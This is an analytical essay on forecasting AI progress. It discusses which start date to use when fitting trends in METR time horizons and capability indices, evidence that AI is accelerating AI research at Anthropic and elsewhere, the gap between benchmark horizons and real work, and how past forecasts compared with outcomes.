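In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If so, the line is steep because the company was catching up, and its slope will fall when the backlog is gone. gw presents this as the hypothesis that other explanations should have to improve on,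 not as established fact.

The break also does not appear in ECI or a second index, which measure what finished models can do. METR hypothesized in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

When reasoning models arrived, capability scores rose without a matching change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Pretraining loss doesn't cover that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities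 for pacing the frontier*. A forecaster therefore can't use a break in one measure's trend to choose the start date for fitting the other's.

### Why progress may have sped up

Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that growth might have been faster since 2024 because developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this training would more likely than not raise the long-run growth rate, but warned that it might be a one-time boost. They also expected AI to start doing a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, about where the best public models are now.

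The main evidence that this is happening comes from Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an internal version of ECI (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Overall, METR estimated a twofold acceleration, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) had built a detailed model of AI progress. In its most aggressive version, an AI-driven speed-up as large as METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance. After METR's report, they brought their forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027.

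Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) accepts METR's conclusion and points out that Anthropic's staff report a roughly twelvefold boost from internal models, close to what a simple model of research would require. She also notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted.

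The public data have other explanations. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration in ECI was mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration then, but showed a similar one, about twofold, in late 2025. Training models to reason, which Anthropic adopted later, could have caused both. If so, progress in the best available models did not accelerate twice, and a forecaster who multiplied the two accelerations would count the same cause twice.

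The choice of models also matters. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's Anthropic chart with only public models, only the largest models, and other subsets. The data also fitted well to a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced a larger model family, Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but this version also includes some real acceleration. To address the selection problem, Epoch prepared its data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Its conclusions held in all four.

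Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so Google's evidence is not entirely consistent.

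These explanations imply different start dates. If reasoning training permanently raised the rate of progress, data from before 2024 should have little influence on the slope. If companies were catching up or spending unusually fast, growth may return toward the older trend, which would make the older data relevant again. If AI is speeding up its own development, even a line through the last two years will be too shallow.

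### Benchmarks and real work

A window that suits a benchmark may also be wrong for the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the most capable model in September 2026, the benchmark figure was 26.7 hours, while the company data implied roughly ten minutes.

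Naam attributes much of the gap to task selection, since benchmarks tend to use clear-cut problems that a computer can score. The gap may also arise because METR times people who are new to a project. In a small test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors new to the project took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If the companies measured tasks by their own employees' time, this difference could account for much of a 33-fold gap.

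A gap of constant size would not affect the choice of start date, because both horizons would double at the same speed. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026 much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is direct evidence about real work. Someone forecasting how much AI will do inside companies should give it more weight than a longer series of benchmark scores.

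### How forecasters fared

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, many of them from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. All three groups underestimated progress, experts the least.

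| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

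Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. He attributes his errors partly to relying on older data. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between it and the older trend. Progress then followed the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

The halfway forecasts may have been reasonable at the time. With so few models after a possible break, a compromise between the full record and the recent data is also the right choice in theory, and even a reasonable compromise will be too low if the faster trend turns out to be real. Keeping the same weights as new models arrived would have been a mistake. Todd says he had corrected this by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

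He also had not fully appreciated that on a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This error was separate from his choice of window. A forecaster who extends low scores by equal percentage points will predict progress that is too slow, even with perfect weights on the data. This may explain some of the panel's errors too, but Todd's review doesn't describe how the other forecasters reasoned.

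Not all misses came from fitting a trend. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026. The researchers had no series of earlier successes to extrapolate. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

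The misses are also less independent than they look. Mathematics scores, coding scores, horizons and revenue all rose because the same few models improved, so the many forecasts that were too low are closer to one miss than to a dozen. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 now looks too high, and events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly finds that people who extended steady trends in AI capabilities did well on the technology but much worse on politics and culture.

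Reacting to the newest data point is also risky. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median forecast to 24. A month later METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she raised her forecast to more than 100. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her January forecast. The November tasks were new and harder, so this result is not a fair test of either forecast. But the February estimate was too uncertain to be more than weak evidence for raising the forecast fourfold, since the top of its confidence interval was about twelve times the bottom.

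### Choosing a start date

Models released since 2024 deserve most of the weight in forecasts of benchmark performance about a year ahead. The faster pace since then appears in several measures, has lasted about two years, and plausibly comes from reasoning training. Since those models are few, averaging over several start dates is safer than relying on one. Averaging the doublings per year in METR's three fits to the revised tasks gives a doubling time of about four months, which would take the time horizon from 27 hours to about 200 hours in a year.

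Older data should count for more in longer-range forecasts, because a temporary boost would have time to fade. The range also widens quickly. Two years after a 27-hour horizon, the seven-month trend gives about 290 hours and the 3.6-month trend about 2,700. A forecaster who thinks AI is already speeding up AI research should put some probability above that range, because a straight line assumes a constant pace whatever its start date.
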